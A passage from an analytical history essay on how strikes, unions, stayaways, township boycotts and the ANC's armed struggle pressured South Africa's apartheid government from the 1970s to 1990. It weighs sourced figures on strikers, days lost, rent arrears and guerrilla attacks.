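Falling profits in manufacturing make it hard to argue, as the radicals did, that apartheid served employers in general. Nicoli Nattrass's calculations, which Nattrass and Seekings summarise, show mining profit rates rising in the 1950s, as the radicals would expect. But in manufacturing, the sector that came to matter most, the rate fell steadily through the 1960s, 1970s and early 1980s. Protected and inefficient factories were part of the cause, so the fall does not prove that apartheid was to blame. Moll also found that half of 20 comparable middle-income countries grew faster than South Africa even in the boom of the 1960s. Apartheid helped some employers, mainly farmers and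 mine owners, and became increasingly expensive for others.

### Schools, skills and the cost of replacing a worker

The demand for skills also brought African workers more education and training. African secondary school enrolment more than doubled between 1970 and 1975. Employers and the state set up industrial training centres, which taught 174 people in 1975 and 15,750 in 1985. Schools remained unequal, and in 1982, 85 per cent of African teachers had no teaching diploma beyond secondary school, against 3 per cent of white teachers. Even so, by 1980 fewer than half of African workers in the Johannesburg area were unskilled, whereas until 1960 almost all African workers had been.

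This made them costlier to replace. The factory owner in the first section sacked 100 strikers because replacing them cost only 5,000 rand, while the rise they wanted would have cost 15,600 rand a year. If the strikers were machine operators whose replacements needed 13 weeks of training and produced nothing in that time, sacking them would cost 65,000 rand, more than four years of the rise. Even if the trainees worked at half speed, it would cost 32,500 rand, about two years of the rise. The owner would then have good reason to negotiate, even if unemployed people were waiting to take the jobs.

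## How much power did strikes and unions give Black workers?

It was a crime for Africans to strike until 1973, and governments often used force against those who did. When 74,000 African miners stopped work over pay in 1946, police drove men underground at bayonet point and broke the strike within four days. Nine miners died. African unions had about 150,000 members at the time, but only 16,040 by 1969, when 13 unions were left.

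These figures come from *The Durban Strikes 1973* (Turner, 1974). Richard Turner, a political scientist at the University of Natal, began the research, but the government banned him in February 1973, so the first edition could not carry his name.

### Durban, 1973

The strikes began on 9 January 1973 at Coronation Brick and Tile, on the northern outskirts of Durban. At three in the morning a group of workers woke the others and told them to go to the football stadium instead of to work. Nearly 2,000 people, the entire African workforce, stayed out. The minimum cash wage was 8.97 rand a week, and they asked for 20 rand and later 30. The official minimum for their industry had not changed since 1967. Many expected a rise because the Zulu paramount chief, Goodwill Zwelithini, had spoken to them about pay a few months earlier. The workers went back when he promised to negotiate for them. They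 turned down an increase of 1.50 rand a week and grudgingly accepted one of 2.07 rand.

Workers at several smaller firms followed. On 25 January workers at a textile mill of the Frame Group went on strike, and within days all the group's mills in Natal had stopped. On 5 February city workers joined the strikes. Two days later about 30,000 people were on strike, 16,000 of them employed by the city. Rubbish piled up, the gravediggers stopped work, and white volunteers unloaded 80 railway trucks of fresh produce at the market. The city then told its workers to accept 2 rand more a week or lose their jobs, and nearly all of them returned the next day.

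Low pay was the main cause of the strikes. Turner's team interviewed 95 African workers on buses and at the office of a workers' benefit fund, and 98 per cent said the aim was higher wages. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but other evidence supports the finding. Weavers' wages in the blanket mills rose by 13 per cent between 1955 and 1969, while prices rose by 41 per cent. The sociologist Geoffrey Wood adds that inflation rose from 7.3 per cent in 1972 to 10 per cent in 1973, and that Black unemployment fell slightly, which may have made workers more willing to risk their jobs.

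Managers nearly always asked the strikers to elect a committee, and the strikers usually refused. The day before the Coronation strike, the company had put up a notice promising severe punishment for ringleaders, so nobody wanted to look like one. Legally, a stoppage became a strike only when workers made specific demands, so many insisted that they had only stopped work because they wanted more money. Striking together also protected them. One worker explained that if a whole firm struck, "we can't all be fired at once".

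This ambiguity also makes the strikers hard to count. Official strike statistics came from employers, who did not have to report a stoppage if the workers had made no identifiable demand. Geoffrey Wood puts the number of strikers in the Durban wave at 61,000. South African History Online puts it at close to 100,000 by the end of March, about half of the city's African workers. The official total for the whole country in 1973 was 98,378, so the higher figure can be right only if employers left out many strikers. Turner thought that the strikes had probably affected more than 150 firms.

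Most strikers won between 1.50 and 2.50 rand more a week, far less than they had asked for. The municipal workers, who earned 13 rand on average and had demanded 10 more, got 2 rand, a rise of about 15 per cent. Many firms that had no strike also raised wages, to avoid one. Three-quarters of the workers Turner's team interviewed said people were still dissatisfied, and 70 per cent expected more strikes.

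The government reacted mildly by its own standards. Police baton-charged one march of municipal workers and arrested 106 people. A court fined them 30 rand each, with 25 rand suspended. Police also used tear gas at Hammarsdale, an industrial area outside the city, but otherwise mostly watched. Geoffrey Wood attributes this restraint to surprise and to the lack of visible leaders, since police could detain a few organisers but hardly a whole workforce. He also notes that only 3 per cent of strikes that year ended in dismissals. But in September police opened fire on strikers at the Western Deep Levels gold mine and killed 12 of them, according to South African History Online.

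### Why the government legalised African unions

Parliament amended the law in 1973 so that Africans could strike legally, but only after a long procedure. It also promoted factory committees as a substitute for unions, but workers had little use for them. The government had offered committees since 1953, and after twenty years only 24 statutory ones existed in the whole country.

*Writing the 1973 Durban strikes* (Bonnin, 2024) shows that historians have increasingly treated the strikes as the birth of the independent unions. But Harriet Bolton, an official of the registered unions, and a group of white students had already set up a benefit fund for African workers in Durban. By one account that Geoffrey Wood cites, the fund grew from 2,000 members before the strikes to 60,000 afterwards. New unions in metal, textiles and chemicals followed, but they had no legal standing and employers could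 ignore them.

In 1977 the government appointed a commission under Nic Wiehahn, a professor of labour law, to review the country's labour laws. Its first report, in 1979, recommended allowing African workers to join registered unions, mostly as a means of control. Registered unions had to open their accounts to an official and could not affiliate to political parties. African unions were free of these rules because the law did not recognise them. The commission argued that registering them was safer than leaving them alone and risking their unsupervised growth, or banning them and driving them underground.

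Many of the independent unions recognised registration as a trap and refused it. Between 1980 and 1982 the government detained leaders and members of several of these unions. But employers facing strikes increasingly dealt with whichever union their workers had joined, registered or not, and the government stopped trying to force registration. From 1981 the same controls applied to registered and unregistered unions.

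Other unions registered and used what the law offered. They could have employers deduct members' dues from wages, call legal strikes, and take unfair dismissals to a new industrial court, which could order employers to reinstate workers. This made it harder for employers to use their easiest response to a strike, which was to sack the strikers and hire others. By 1985 the independent unions had about 450 recognition agreements with employers. Their claimed membership had risen from 144,000 in 1979 to 717,000, according to Geoffrey Wood's 1989 thesis, *Strikes and Stayaways in Relation to Political Developments in South Africa 1970-1987*.

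He concludes that the reform failed as a method of control because the government wanted Black workers to accept its rules for industrial disputes but denied them any say in making those rules. Unlike white miners after 1922, African miners could not pursue their demands through parliament, and their unions became one of the few legal places to make political demands.

### Members and strikes to 1990

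Union membership grew most after several unions merged into COSATU in December 1985. The federation began with some 500,000 members, according to an article that New Frame republished, and had about 1.2 million by 1990. The official figures, rounded, show the trend by year.

| | Members of registered unions, all races | Working days lost in strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 700,000 | 67,000 |
| 1980 | 810,000 | 175,000 |
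| 1981 | 1,050,000 | 227,000 |
| 1982 | 1,230,000 | 302,000 |
| 1983 | 1,290,000 | 125,000 |
| 1984 | 1,410,000 | 380,000 |
| 1985 | 1,390,000 | 678,000 |
| 1986 | 1,700,000 | 1,309,000 |
| 1987 | 1,880,000 | 5,825,000 |
| 1988 | 2,080,000 | 914,000 |
| 1989 | 2,130,000 | 1,239,000 |
| 1990 | 2,460,000 | 2,730,000 |

For comparison, employers lost 229,000 working days to strikes in 1973. The membership column leaves out unregistered unions, and the members it covers in 1979 were mainly white, Coloured and Indian, so most of the increase came from Africans. By the end of the 1980s about 40 per cent of workers belonged to a union. Macun (1993) compares this with 42 per cent in West Germany.

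The figures for days lost are probably too low, for the same reason as in 1973, and they also leave out political strikes. EBSCO's *South African Black Workers Strike* puts the loss from wage disputes in 1987 alone at more than 6.6 million days.

Geoffrey Wood found that strikes tended to fall as Black unemployment rose in the 1970s, as would be expected when strikers became easier to replace. In the mid-1980s, however, both rose together. Wood takes this as evidence that politics was driving the strikes, though unions and the industrial court had also made dismissal less of a threat. Yearly totals over so short a period cannot separate the two effects.

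More strikes did not always bring better pay. Black workers' real wages rose along with strikes between 1980 and 1984, then began to fall even though strikes kept increasing. Unions could win a larger share of a firm's earnings, but there was less to win once the economy had stopped growing.

### Did machines give workers their power?

The sociologist Edward Webster attributed the unions' rise to changes in the work itself. In *Cast in a Racial Mould* (1985), a study of metal foundries, he argued that machines had ended white craftsmen's control of the work and shifted it to semi-skilled operators, most of them African. These operators worked together in large plants, could stop production by leaving a few machines idle, and were costly to replace. In Webster's account, the new metal union built its strength on them.

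Turner's study of the textile mills supports part of this. At one of the largest mills in Durban, only 11 per cent of the weekly-paid workers were unskilled, while 75 per cent ran looms and other machines or did similar work. New operators needed up to a month of training and then several months of practice to reach the output that earned a bonus. Turner thought this greatly strengthened the operators' bargaining position. The textile strikes were among the longest of the wave.

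The size of the 1973 pay rises fits less well with the argument that the cost of replacing operators decided who won. After a week on strike, the Frame weavers and spinners got 1 to 2.50 rand more, with one day's strike pay. The city's street cleaners and drain diggers got 2 rand more after three days, and the brickworkers got 2.07. By that argument, the mills should have paid noticeably more than the city or the brickworks. Smith and Nephew, a textile firm that paid more and soon recognised the union, had a more progressive labour policy than Frame.

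Webster's argument is stronger as an explanation of why unions lasted after the strikes. A union needs members who stay in the same workplace long enough to elect representatives and pay dues, and employers had more reason to keep trained operators than to keep labourers. But the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM), which became the largest union in the country, grew in an industry where most workers were migrants on contract. The company hostels where the miners lived together helped the union, because organisers could reach thousands of them at once.

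### The mineworkers' strike of August 1987

Before the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM), protest on the mines had often ended in bloodshed. *Conflict on South African Mines, 1972-1979* (Horner and Kooy, 1980) counts 81 incidents in seven years, in which 205 workers died. The NUM formed in 1982 under Cyril Ramaphosa, a lawyer, and in 1984 led the first legal strike by Black miners. In 1987 it tried to win a national wage agreement.

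The union asked for a rise of 30 per cent, danger pay and better death benefits. The Chamber of Mines refused, and its member companies unilaterally raised pay by between 15 and 23 per cent. Prices were rising by about 16 per cent a year, so the lowest of these increases was a small cut in real pay. The miners went on strike on the night of 9 August.

Both sides had reason to distort the number of strikers, and their figures were far apart:

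- On the first day the union claimed 340,000 and the Chamber admitted to about 130,000. Independent monitors counted 230,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa mine strike is also test of political wills*.
- By the end the Chamber had raised its figure to 240,000 at most, while the union said that more than 340,000 had been out at the peak.
- The union's own newsletter, National Union of Mineworkers' *NUM News* (1987), later gave 360,000.

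The independent Labour Monitoring Group complained that the mine owners would not help check the claims, according to the Mail & Guardian's *As strike heats up, Anglo warn* (1987). The Chamber's mines employed 545,000 Black miners, so between two-fifths and two-thirds of them struck. The Chamber accepted that about a third of its mines had effectively shut down. Since the independent figure is close to the Chamber's final one, about 240,000 strikers seems the safest estimate.

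The 1987 mineworkers' strike lasted three weeks and was the largest that Black miners had ever held. The union gained better holiday pay and death benefits but accepted the wages the companies had imposed. The Los Angeles Times' *Mineworkers' Strike Ends in S. Africa* reported nine deaths, most of them in clashes with mine security guards. Three of the dead were apparently miners killed by other workers for refusing to strike.

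A rough calculation shows why the owners could hold out. The same report put average pay after the imposed increase at about $285 a month, or some 570 rand. If the increase averaged 19 per cent, the union's 30 per cent would have brought pay to about 623 rand. For 545,000 miners, the difference would have cost the companies roughly 350 million rand every year. The usual estimate of revenue lost in the strike is 250 million rand, and the companies saved at least 75 million rand in wages. At that rate, the strike would have had to last about seven months to cost the owners as much as five years of the extra pay. Some stockbrokers put the loss at up to $15 million a day, or about 450 million rand over the strike's 15 weekdays, which is still only about fifteen months of the extra pay.

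The miners could not stay out for anywhere near seven months. According to Time magazine, together they were losing more than $2 million a day, and strike funds were illegal. They also depended on their employers for food and lodging. The union had advised them to return to the homelands and neighbouring countries, but that left the mines free to recruit while they were away.

In the third week of the strike, the owners began mass dismissals. Anglo American, reputedly the most liberal of the mining houses, fired at least 36,000 workers and threatened to fire 20,000 more. An associated company fired nearly 10,000. South African History Online puts the total at about 50,000, roughly one striker in seven by the union's count. The companies could not have replaced all the strikers at once, but they could dismiss workers one mine at a time until the others feared they would be next.

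The threat was credible because many unemployed people wanted the jobs. But at a smaller mine that year, where 400 workers had struck in sympathy, local chiefs reportedly told villagers not to take the strikers' places. The Mail & Guardian reported that people then stopped coming to the gate to look for work. To keep replacements away from the big mines, the union would have needed the support of villages across several countries.

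Ramaphosa called the result a stalemate and said the union had gone back to preserve its organisation for the next round. Another official thought that if the companies had sent everyone home, the union might have needed three years to recover. *Could the mineworkers have won?* (1987), in the Marxist journal *Inqaba Ya Basebenzi*, was more critical, noting that the strike had won nothing more on wages and that the companies were refusing to take back the most active members. Both descriptions are fair, because the strike failed in its main aim, but the largest Black union survived and had shown that it could close a third of an industry that earned about half of South Africa's foreign exchange. Anglo American also closed two unprofitable shafts, the start of job losses that would later weaken the union far more than the dismissals had.

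### Stayaways and the 1988 labour law

A stayaway was a political strike in which workers across many industries stayed at home for a day or more. Employers usually could not meet the demands, such as withdrawing troops from the townships or releasing prisoners, so a stayaway affected the government indirectly. It cost employers money, and the organisers hoped that employers would then press the government to change.

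On 5 and 6 November 1984, unions and student groups called the first large stayaway of the decade in the industrial region around Johannesburg. Estimates of how many workers took part range from 300,000 to 800,000. Sasol, which made petrol from coal, dismissed about 6,000 of its workers but later rehired most of them. On May Day 1986 about 1.5 million workers stayed at home, and in most urban areas between 70 and 100 per cent of Black workers were absent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *1 Million Blacks Stay Away From Jobs in S. Africa*. That day accounted for more lost working time than all the strikes in the official returns for the year. According to EBSCO, 3.5 million days were lost to political action in 1986.

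Stayaways had some advantages over ordinary strikes. Workers lost a day or two of pay instead of three weeks', and firms found it harder to dismiss people when every employer in town was short of staff at once. But employers could plan for a short stoppage and make up some of the lost output. An indefinite general strike would have hurt them much more, but workers without savings or strike funds could not have sustained one. Stayaways also depended on support in the townships, where consumer boycotts were part of the same protests.

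The government then tried to weaken the unions by law. In February 1988 it barred COSATU from most political activity and effectively banned the UDF. A bill before parliament would restrict sympathy strikes and let employers sue unions for losses caused by illegal strikes. Geoffrey Wood describes the bill as a way to leave repression to employers, who would take the unions to court and share the blame.

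COSATU and a smaller federation responded with a stayaway from 6 to 8 June 1988, the largest up to that point. The organisers estimated that between 2.5 and 3 million workers took part, though numbers fell after the first day. Parliament passed the law anyway, and it took effect that September. Days lost in strikes fell by more than four-fifths from 1987 to 1988, mainly because there was no repeat of the 1987 mineworkers' strike.

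The unions kept up the campaign in the factories. They banned overtime, proposed their own version of the law to individual employers, and called another stayaway at the time of the September 1989 general election. Many employers found that the new law caused more disputes than it settled. In May 1990 the employers' main national body agreed with the two federations on removing the most contested clauses. By then De Klerk had lifted the ban on the ANC, so the unions' campaign was not the only pressure on the government. In 1991 parliament, which still had no African members, amended the law largely as the unions and employers had agreed.

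## Did revolt and boycotts in the townships make the country ungovernable?

Strikes put pressure on employers, but the longest and bloodiest protest of the 1980s took place in the townships where workers and their families lived. It began on 3 September 1984 in the Vaal Triangle, an industrial area south of Johannesburg, when residents protested against a rent increase. A new constitution came into force the same day.

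### The constitution and the rents

White voters had approved the constitution by about two to one in a referendum in November 1983. It created a parliament of three chambers, with 178 white members, 85 Coloured and 45 Indian, so white members outnumbered the other two groups combined. If the chambers disagreed about a bill, a council could decide it, and the white chamber and the president chose most of the council's members. Africans had no chamber, because the government held that they should vote in the homelands. Fewer than a third of registered Coloured voters and about a fifth of registered Indian voters took part in the first elections in August 1984.

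The government offered Africans in the townships elected local councils, but few people wanted them. *Kwazakele* (Cherry 2000), a study of a Port Elizabeth township, puts turnout in late 1983 at about 20 per cent of registered voters and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of all adults, since most residents had not registered.

The councils were also short of money. The shops and factories whose taxes helped fund white towns were mostly outside the township boundaries, and the government wanted the councils to fund themselves. The Lekoa council, in the Vaal Triangle, announced a rent increase of 56 per cent. According to the *TRC Final Report* of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses after white rule ended, the increase affected at least 300,000 people who already paid some of the highest rents in the country. On the first day of the revolt, a crowd killed Lekoa's deputy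 mayor outside his home.

The government had faced a township revolt before, in 1976. On 16 June schoolchildren in Soweto marched against an order to teach some subjects in Afrikaans, and police shot at them. Protest spread across the country, and 575 people died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Africa Blacks Plan Mass Action*. In Port Elizabeth that August and September, crowds stoned 89 buses and made arson attacks on 20 schools and five liquor stores. The young people who led the revolt left few lasting organisations, and most of their parents took no part. Cherry writes that activists who began organising again around 1980, some of them just out of prison, set out to correct both faults.

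### Who ran the revolt

The UDF, the alliance formed against the new constitution, claimed about two million supporters through its member groups. It did not start the revolt, and its general secretary, Popo Molefe, said it was always "trailing behind the masses". In January 1985 the ANC's exiled president, Oliver Tambo, called on people to make the country ungovernable, but by then residents of the Vaal Triangle had been trying to do so for four months.

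The revolt was not national at first. Soweto stayed largely quiet through 1984, as Seekings (1988) describes in *Why was Soweto Different*, and conflict became general and sustained only in 1985 and 1986. Port Elizabeth had almost no political violence until late 1984. Then pupils boycotted their schools, police shot at them, and crowds attacked the homes of councillors and Black policemen. In March 1985 police killed at least 19 people marching to a funeral in Langa, a township in nearby Uitenhage. Eight Port Elizabeth councillors resigned soon afterwards.

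As the councils collapsed, residents set up their own committees. The people of a street would meet and elect nine to twelve members, often middle-aged, and larger area committees sat above the street committees. The committees dealt with theft, quarrels and the running of protests. They also meant that the police could no longer stop the movement by arresting a few well-known leaders. Residents painted out house numbers to confuse the police and dug trenches to stop armoured vehicles.

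Gangs of young men known as *amabutho* fought the police and answered to nobody. They killed suspected informers, sometimes with a burning tyre around the neck, which South Africans called the necklace. In July 1986 they killed a Kwazakele school principal, his wife, their 12-year-old daughter and two relatives, after the wife had reportedly argued with youths who tried to take her car. UDF supporters also fought a local war with a smaller rival, the Azanian People's Organisation (AZAPO). Cherry found that residents were proud of having run their own township and thought the street committees had reduced crime, but disliked the violence that came with them. She thinks more people would have been killed without the committees, and gives two cases in which older members stopped the young men from attacking someone.

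### The Port Elizabeth boycott of 1985

Unemployed people cannot strike, but they can boycott shops. In April 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Boycotts* put Black unemployment in Port Elizabeth at 70 per cent and reported that Black shoppers provided more than 80 per cent of city-centre shops' income. The unemployment figure looks too high, since much of the shoppers' money must have come from wages. But the shops clearly depended on Black customers, who had no vote.

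Suppose a shop outside the townships takes 100,000 rand a month, spends 70,000 on stock and 20,000 on staff and premises, and keeps 10,000. If a boycott cuts its sales by four-fifths, it takes 20,000 rand, spends 14,000 on stock and still owes 20,000 for staff and premises. It now loses 14,000 rand a month, which leaves it 24,000 worse off than before. If the lost 80,000 rand of sales came from 800 households, and township shops charge a tenth more, the boycott costs each household 10 rand a month, or 8,000 in total. A factory owner could look for other workers, but the shopkeeper had few other customers to find. Until shortly before 1986, the Group Areas Act had also stopped him from opening a branch in the townships.

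According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a group of women suggested the boycott in May 1985 to the Port Elizabeth Black Civic Organisation (PEBCO), the main residents' association. It began on 15 July. The organisers wanted troops out of the townships, an end to segregation in public facilities and to discrimination at work, and news of three PEBCO leaders who had disappeared in May. Security police had killed the three men, and years later a police major applied for amnesty for the killings. After the government declared a state of emergency on 20 July and detained most of the local UDF leaders, the organisers also demanded its repeal and the release of the detainees.

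The traders could not grant any of this themselves, but they could lobby. The chamber of commerce called for Black participation in central government and for the repeal of discriminatory laws. Its director, Tony Gilson, pressed for the release of the boycott's leaders so that he would have someone to negotiate with. The police freed them on 11 November, the army left the townships on 22 November, and a mass meeting suspended the boycott until the end of March. The truce saved the shops' Christmas trade and spared the organisers having to hold the boycott together over the holiday.

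Observers reported complete compliance at the start, but some of it came from fear. A local activist told Cherry that force was "sometimes necessary". Around Pretoria and Johannesburg, where similar boycotts began later that year, youths searched cars and made shoppers eat raw food or drink the cooking oil they had bought, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *South Africa blacks boycott white-owned stores to force change*. Some people were reportedly forced to drink detergent. When the Port Elizabeth leaders announced the truce in one shack settlement, some people threatened to kill them with the necklace. The leaders did not fully control the boycott, which made it harder for them to promise the traders anything.

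The boycott resumed on 1 April 1986. This time the main demands were the release of all political prisoners, the legalisation of banned organisations and talks about a non-racial South Africa. White business leaders had no hope of obtaining these concessions. They had already failed to persuade the government to lift a ban on two of the organisers, which a court lifted instead. In June the government declared a second emergency. Cherry dates the end of the boycott to September, after residents had made sacrifices for months and won nothing.

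*Workers and the Politics of Consumer Boycotts* (Seekings, 1986) describes a boycott in August 1985 in Tumahole, a township outside the small town of Parys, over two local firms that had dismissed seven workers for attending a funeral. Other white shopkeepers also lost trade, while township shopkeepers made large profits, and in the third week the firms began taking the workers back. A second boycott that December had more demands, a fixed end date and less support. One large employer gave its workers vouchers for half-price groceries at a white supermarket, and none of the demands was met. Boycotts seem to have worked best when people in the town could grant what the organisers wanted or persuade someone who could, which made them a poor way to win the vote.

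### The rent boycotts

The first recorded rent boycott began in the Vaal Triangle in September 1984. It cost tenants less than any other form of protest, because they kept the rent money. The state and its councils were the landlords, so they bore the loss directly, whereas a consumer boycott hurt shopkeepers, who might then complain to the government.

| | Townships on rent boycott | Scale |
|---|---|---|
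| End of August 1986 | 48 | 300,000 families; over 250 million rand unpaid since September 1984 |
| End of September 1986 | 54 | up from 49 townships at the start of the month |
| End of 1987 | at least 52 | 267 million rand unpaid since 1986, by the government's count in August |
| February 1988 | Soweto and 54 others | about three-quarters of Soweto's residents not paying |

The first line is from *Rent boycotts*, the second from *Community Protests*, the third from *Third year of rent boycotts* and the last from the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). *The World* also reports that 4 million people lived in the other 54 townships. Emergency rules banned unauthorised reporting on the boycotts, so the counts are rough and come from scattered press reports.

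Councils needed police to evict people who did not pay. In August 1986, when officials tried to evict tenants in Soweto, residents built barricades and police killed at least 24 people. Even at 100 evictions every working day, removing 300,000 families would have taken about twelve years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pretoria's plan to end rent boycott seen as risky* reported that the government also proposed a law to make employers deduct rent from wages, and that it had to give the councils larger subsidies. After 18 months Soweto's council was 127 million rand in deficit, mostly for water, electricity and other services.

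Evictions weakened the boycott in 1988, and more tenants paid. Many boycotters had probably stopped paying because they could not afford the rent or feared that neighbours would punish them for paying, so the number of boycotters overstates the number of committed opponents of apartheid. The councils lost the rent whatever the reason. In 1989 a delegation from Soweto proposed that the authorities cancel the arrears and give tenants their houses. *Popular resistance* reports that boycotts had forced many councils to lower their charges.

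### The two states of emergency

Both emergencies let the police detain people without charge, impose curfews and control meetings. The second was much wider and lasted much longer.

| | First emergency | Second emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July 1985 to March 1986 | From 12 June 1986, renewed every year until 1990 |
| Area | 36 districts, later also the western Cape | The whole country |
| Detained | Almost 8,000 | About 26,000 in the first year |

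During the first state of emergency, prosecutors charged more than 22,000 people, mainly with public violence. The army had joined the police in the townships in October 1984, when some 7,000 soldiers and police surrounded Sebokeng in the Vaal Triangle. Estimates usually put the number of soldiers who served in the townships during 1985 at about 35,000. The first emergency did not stop the revolt, but it alarmed foreign banks.

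In 1986 the police went after the leaders first and then the street committees. In Port Elizabeth they cordoned off whole areas, arrested all the young men and beat many of them. They held ordinary committee members for about two weeks and the main leaders for three years. By the usual count, political violence killed about 880 people in 1985, 1,300 in 1986 and 660 in 1987. Police and soldiers killed many of these people, and many others died in fighting among Black people. The total rose again after 1987, mostly because of a war in Natal between UDF supporters and Inkatha, a Zulu nationalist movement.

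### Had the government won by 1989?

At its height the revolt made some dozens of townships ungovernable, but not the country. Trains ran, mines worked, the government collected its taxes, and the army never came close to losing control of a city. In 1989 the police reported that Port Elizabeth's street committees and people's courts had stopped working. By then the consumer boycotts were over and most UDF leaders were in jail or under restriction. Hermanus du Plessis, the security policeman responsible for Port Elizabeth's townships, later testified that PEBCO had been in control there and had won the war. But he was asking for amnesty for killing its leaders, so he had reason to exaggerate the danger.

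The other reading is that the government could occupy the townships but could not make their residents accept its rule. In January 1988 Port Elizabeth's township council had only two members left. That October, between 6 and 9 per cent of Black residents voted in new council elections, after attackers petrol-bombed the homes of five candidates and shot one dead. The government tried to win people over with taps, roads and plans for street lighting, but did not offer them a vote in parliament. Ryklief argues that although it could suppress the uprising, it could not settle the grievances behind it, and Wood also holds that force could contain the insurgency but not end it.

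The second reading fits the events of 1989 better. A hunger strike by detainees that year helped revive protest, and crowds occupied whites-only beaches and marched into the centre of Port Elizabeth. If the government had won, three years of emergency should have prevented these protests. The emergency had given the government time, but it had to keep soldiers and police in the townships, pay the councils' debts and do without new foreign loans. Port Elizabeth's white city council accepted that PEBCO held the real power in the townships and began negotiating with it over electricity.

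## What did guerrilla war and the end of the Cold War contribute?

For most of its thirty years underground and in exile, the ANC held that only armed force could end white rule. Its armed wing, MK, never came close to defeating the South African army. The government still legalised the ANC in February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall fell, as the communist states that had armed MK were collapsing.

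### Sabotage and exile

MK announced itself with a series of bombs on 16 December 1961. Most of its members had no training, and they used homemade explosives against pass offices, power pylons and police stations. According to Williams, in *The Military Strategy and Doctrine of the Boer Republics*, the commanders hoped sabotage would frighten the government into talks before a real war began, and did not expect it to bring the government down. They therefore tried not to kill anyone. The ANC later told the Truth Commission that MK had coordinated over 190 acts of sabotage by July 1963 without a death or injury, but one saboteur, Petrus Molefe, died on the first night when his own bomb went off.

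The government responded with detention without trial. In July 1963 police raided a farm at Rivonia, near Johannesburg, and captured much of MK's high command. Mandela, its first commander, was already in prison. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that MK carried out no significant attacks inside South Africa from 1964 to 1975. MK sent men through Rhodesia in 1967 and 1968 to open a route home, but Rhodesian forces stopped them. Barrell's *You only win once* describes an ANC that by 1974 was weak, divided and almost entirely in exile or in jail.

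Two events revived MK. Portugal's African empire collapsed in 1974 and 1975, which gave the ANC friendly governments in Mozambique and Angola. Then the Soweto revolt drove thousands of young people across the borders. The ANC had camps and weapons, and *Military Combat Work* (Simpson, 2011) describes the network it had begun to rebuild in Swaziland, Mozambique and Tanzania. According to Lodge's *The A.N.C. Resurgence 1976-1981*, the South African police thought by mid-1978 that about 4,000 refugees were in military training abroad, most of them with the ANC.

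### Attacks and losses after 1976

| | MK attacks |
|---|---|
| 1976–84 | about 265, of which 44 in 1984 |
| 1985 | 136 |
| 1986 | 228 |
| 1987 | 242 |
| 1988 | 300 |
| 1989 | 216 |
| January–May 1990 | about 80 |

These counts come from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which relied on security police records. The Commission considered the records reliable because officers had compiled them for their own use and because its investigations found no attacks missing from them. The police had also counted some sabotage that the security forces carried out to discredit the ANC, and the Commission left out the cases it knew of. Even in 1988, the country averaged less than one attack a day.

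The best evidence on MK's losses is in a doctoral thesis by Howard Barrell, a former ANC member who interviewed many of its strategists. Barrell's *Conclusion* compares 634 guerrilla attacks between 1976 and 1986, nearly all by MK, with 466 guerrillas whom the security forces killed or captured. Calculating a survival rate would require knowing how many fighters crossed the border. But if three people carried out each attack, guerrillas took part in about four attacks on average before they were killed or captured. If each attacker acted alone, the average was between one and two. Barrell concludes that guerrillas inside the country generally survived for a very short time.

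The police also seized far more weapons than MK managed to use:

| 1976–86 | Used | Seized or disarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand grenades | 163 | 1,549 |
| Limpet mines | 150 | 518 |
| Firearms | 82 incidents | 670 |
| Landmines | 33 | 49 |

Landmines probably did better because guerrillas could lay them a few kilometres inside the border and leave. Barrell warns that all these figures come from one side in the conflict, but they match the frustrations that ANC strategists described to him.

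MK killed few soldiers or police. The TRC's *The Liberation Movements from 1960 to 1990* cites police statistics that attribute about 130 deaths to "terrorists" between 1976 and 1986. The dead included about 30 members of the security forces, 60 Black civilians and 40 white civilians. A car bomb outside the air force headquarters in Pretoria in May 1983 killed 19 people and two of the bombers. Barrell reports that township unrest killed 58 members of the security forces between 1984 and 1986, about twice as many in three years as MK had killed in eleven.

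ANC policy was to avoid civilian deaths, but in 1985 a conference at Kabwe, in Zambia, decided that the risk to civilians should no longer hold back attacks on military targets. That December Andrew Zondo, an MK member angry about a South African raid on Lesotho, left a bomb in a shopping centre at Amanzimtoti that killed five people. Zondo had broken ANC policy, but the ANC told the TRC that his anger was understandable. Landmines on farm roads in the Transvaal killed about 23 people by the ANC's estimate, including Black labourers and two guerrillas, and MK stopped laying them because of the civilian deaths.

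The government's forces were much larger than MK, which trained perhaps 10,000 people in all, most of whom never left the camps abroad. In the mid-1980s the Defence Force had roughly 100,000 full-time troops, most of them conscripts, and could call up several hundred thousand part-time soldiers. The police had about 50,000 officers. These figures for the government's forces are approximate because the reference works that published them tended to rely on South African propaganda, according to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*. Exiled war resisters got a better picture by interviewing deserters and studying call-up papers.

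### Did "armed propaganda" work?

The ANC reviewed its strategy in 1978 and 1979, as Barrell's *The Turn to the Masses* describes, and afterwards called its attacks "armed propaganda". The idea was that a successful attack on a well-known target would show that the state was vulnerable, so people would be less afraid and would join political organisations, which could later hide guerrillas and support a larger war. In June 1980 MK blew up fuel tanks at Sasol, and the smoke was visible from Johannesburg for three days. Lodge notes that MK also timed bombings in Soweto to support a campaign against rent increases, and attacked a police station in a district where the government had recently resettled people by force.

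Barrell thinks the term was partly a way to dignify failure, because the ANC had meant the attacks of 1976 to 1979 to start a people's war. He found that armed activity seldom, if ever, led people to organise. The timing of the attacks supports him. MK carried out only 44 in the year the township revolt began and three times as many the year after, so the revolt seems to have encouraged the guerrillas more than the other way round. Unions and civic associations had also grown for other reasons, mainly pay and rents.

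Gay Seidman, a sociologist, replies in *Guerrillas in their Midst* (2001) that scholars, including herself, had neglected the armed struggle. She explains that activists hid their links to the underground to protect themselves, and that researchers were more comfortable writing about peaceful protest. Crowds in the 1980s sang about MK, carried cardboard bazookas and draped coffins in ANC colours. She quotes Archie Gumede, a leader of the UDF, who said that MK's attacks on the economy amounted to "flea bites" but that the armed struggle had "boosted morale". This is good evidence that protesters admired MK, but weaker evidence that they would not have protested without it.

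The ANC also struggled to get publicity, because under the emergency the police could suppress reports of attacks. In May 1987 the ANC claimed that its units had killed 12 policemen in Soweto and six soldiers in Ventersdorp, but the press had reported only one of these deaths, according to *Armed struggle*, a 1987 article in an anti-apartheid bulletin. Either most people never heard of these attacks, or the ANC was exaggerating them.

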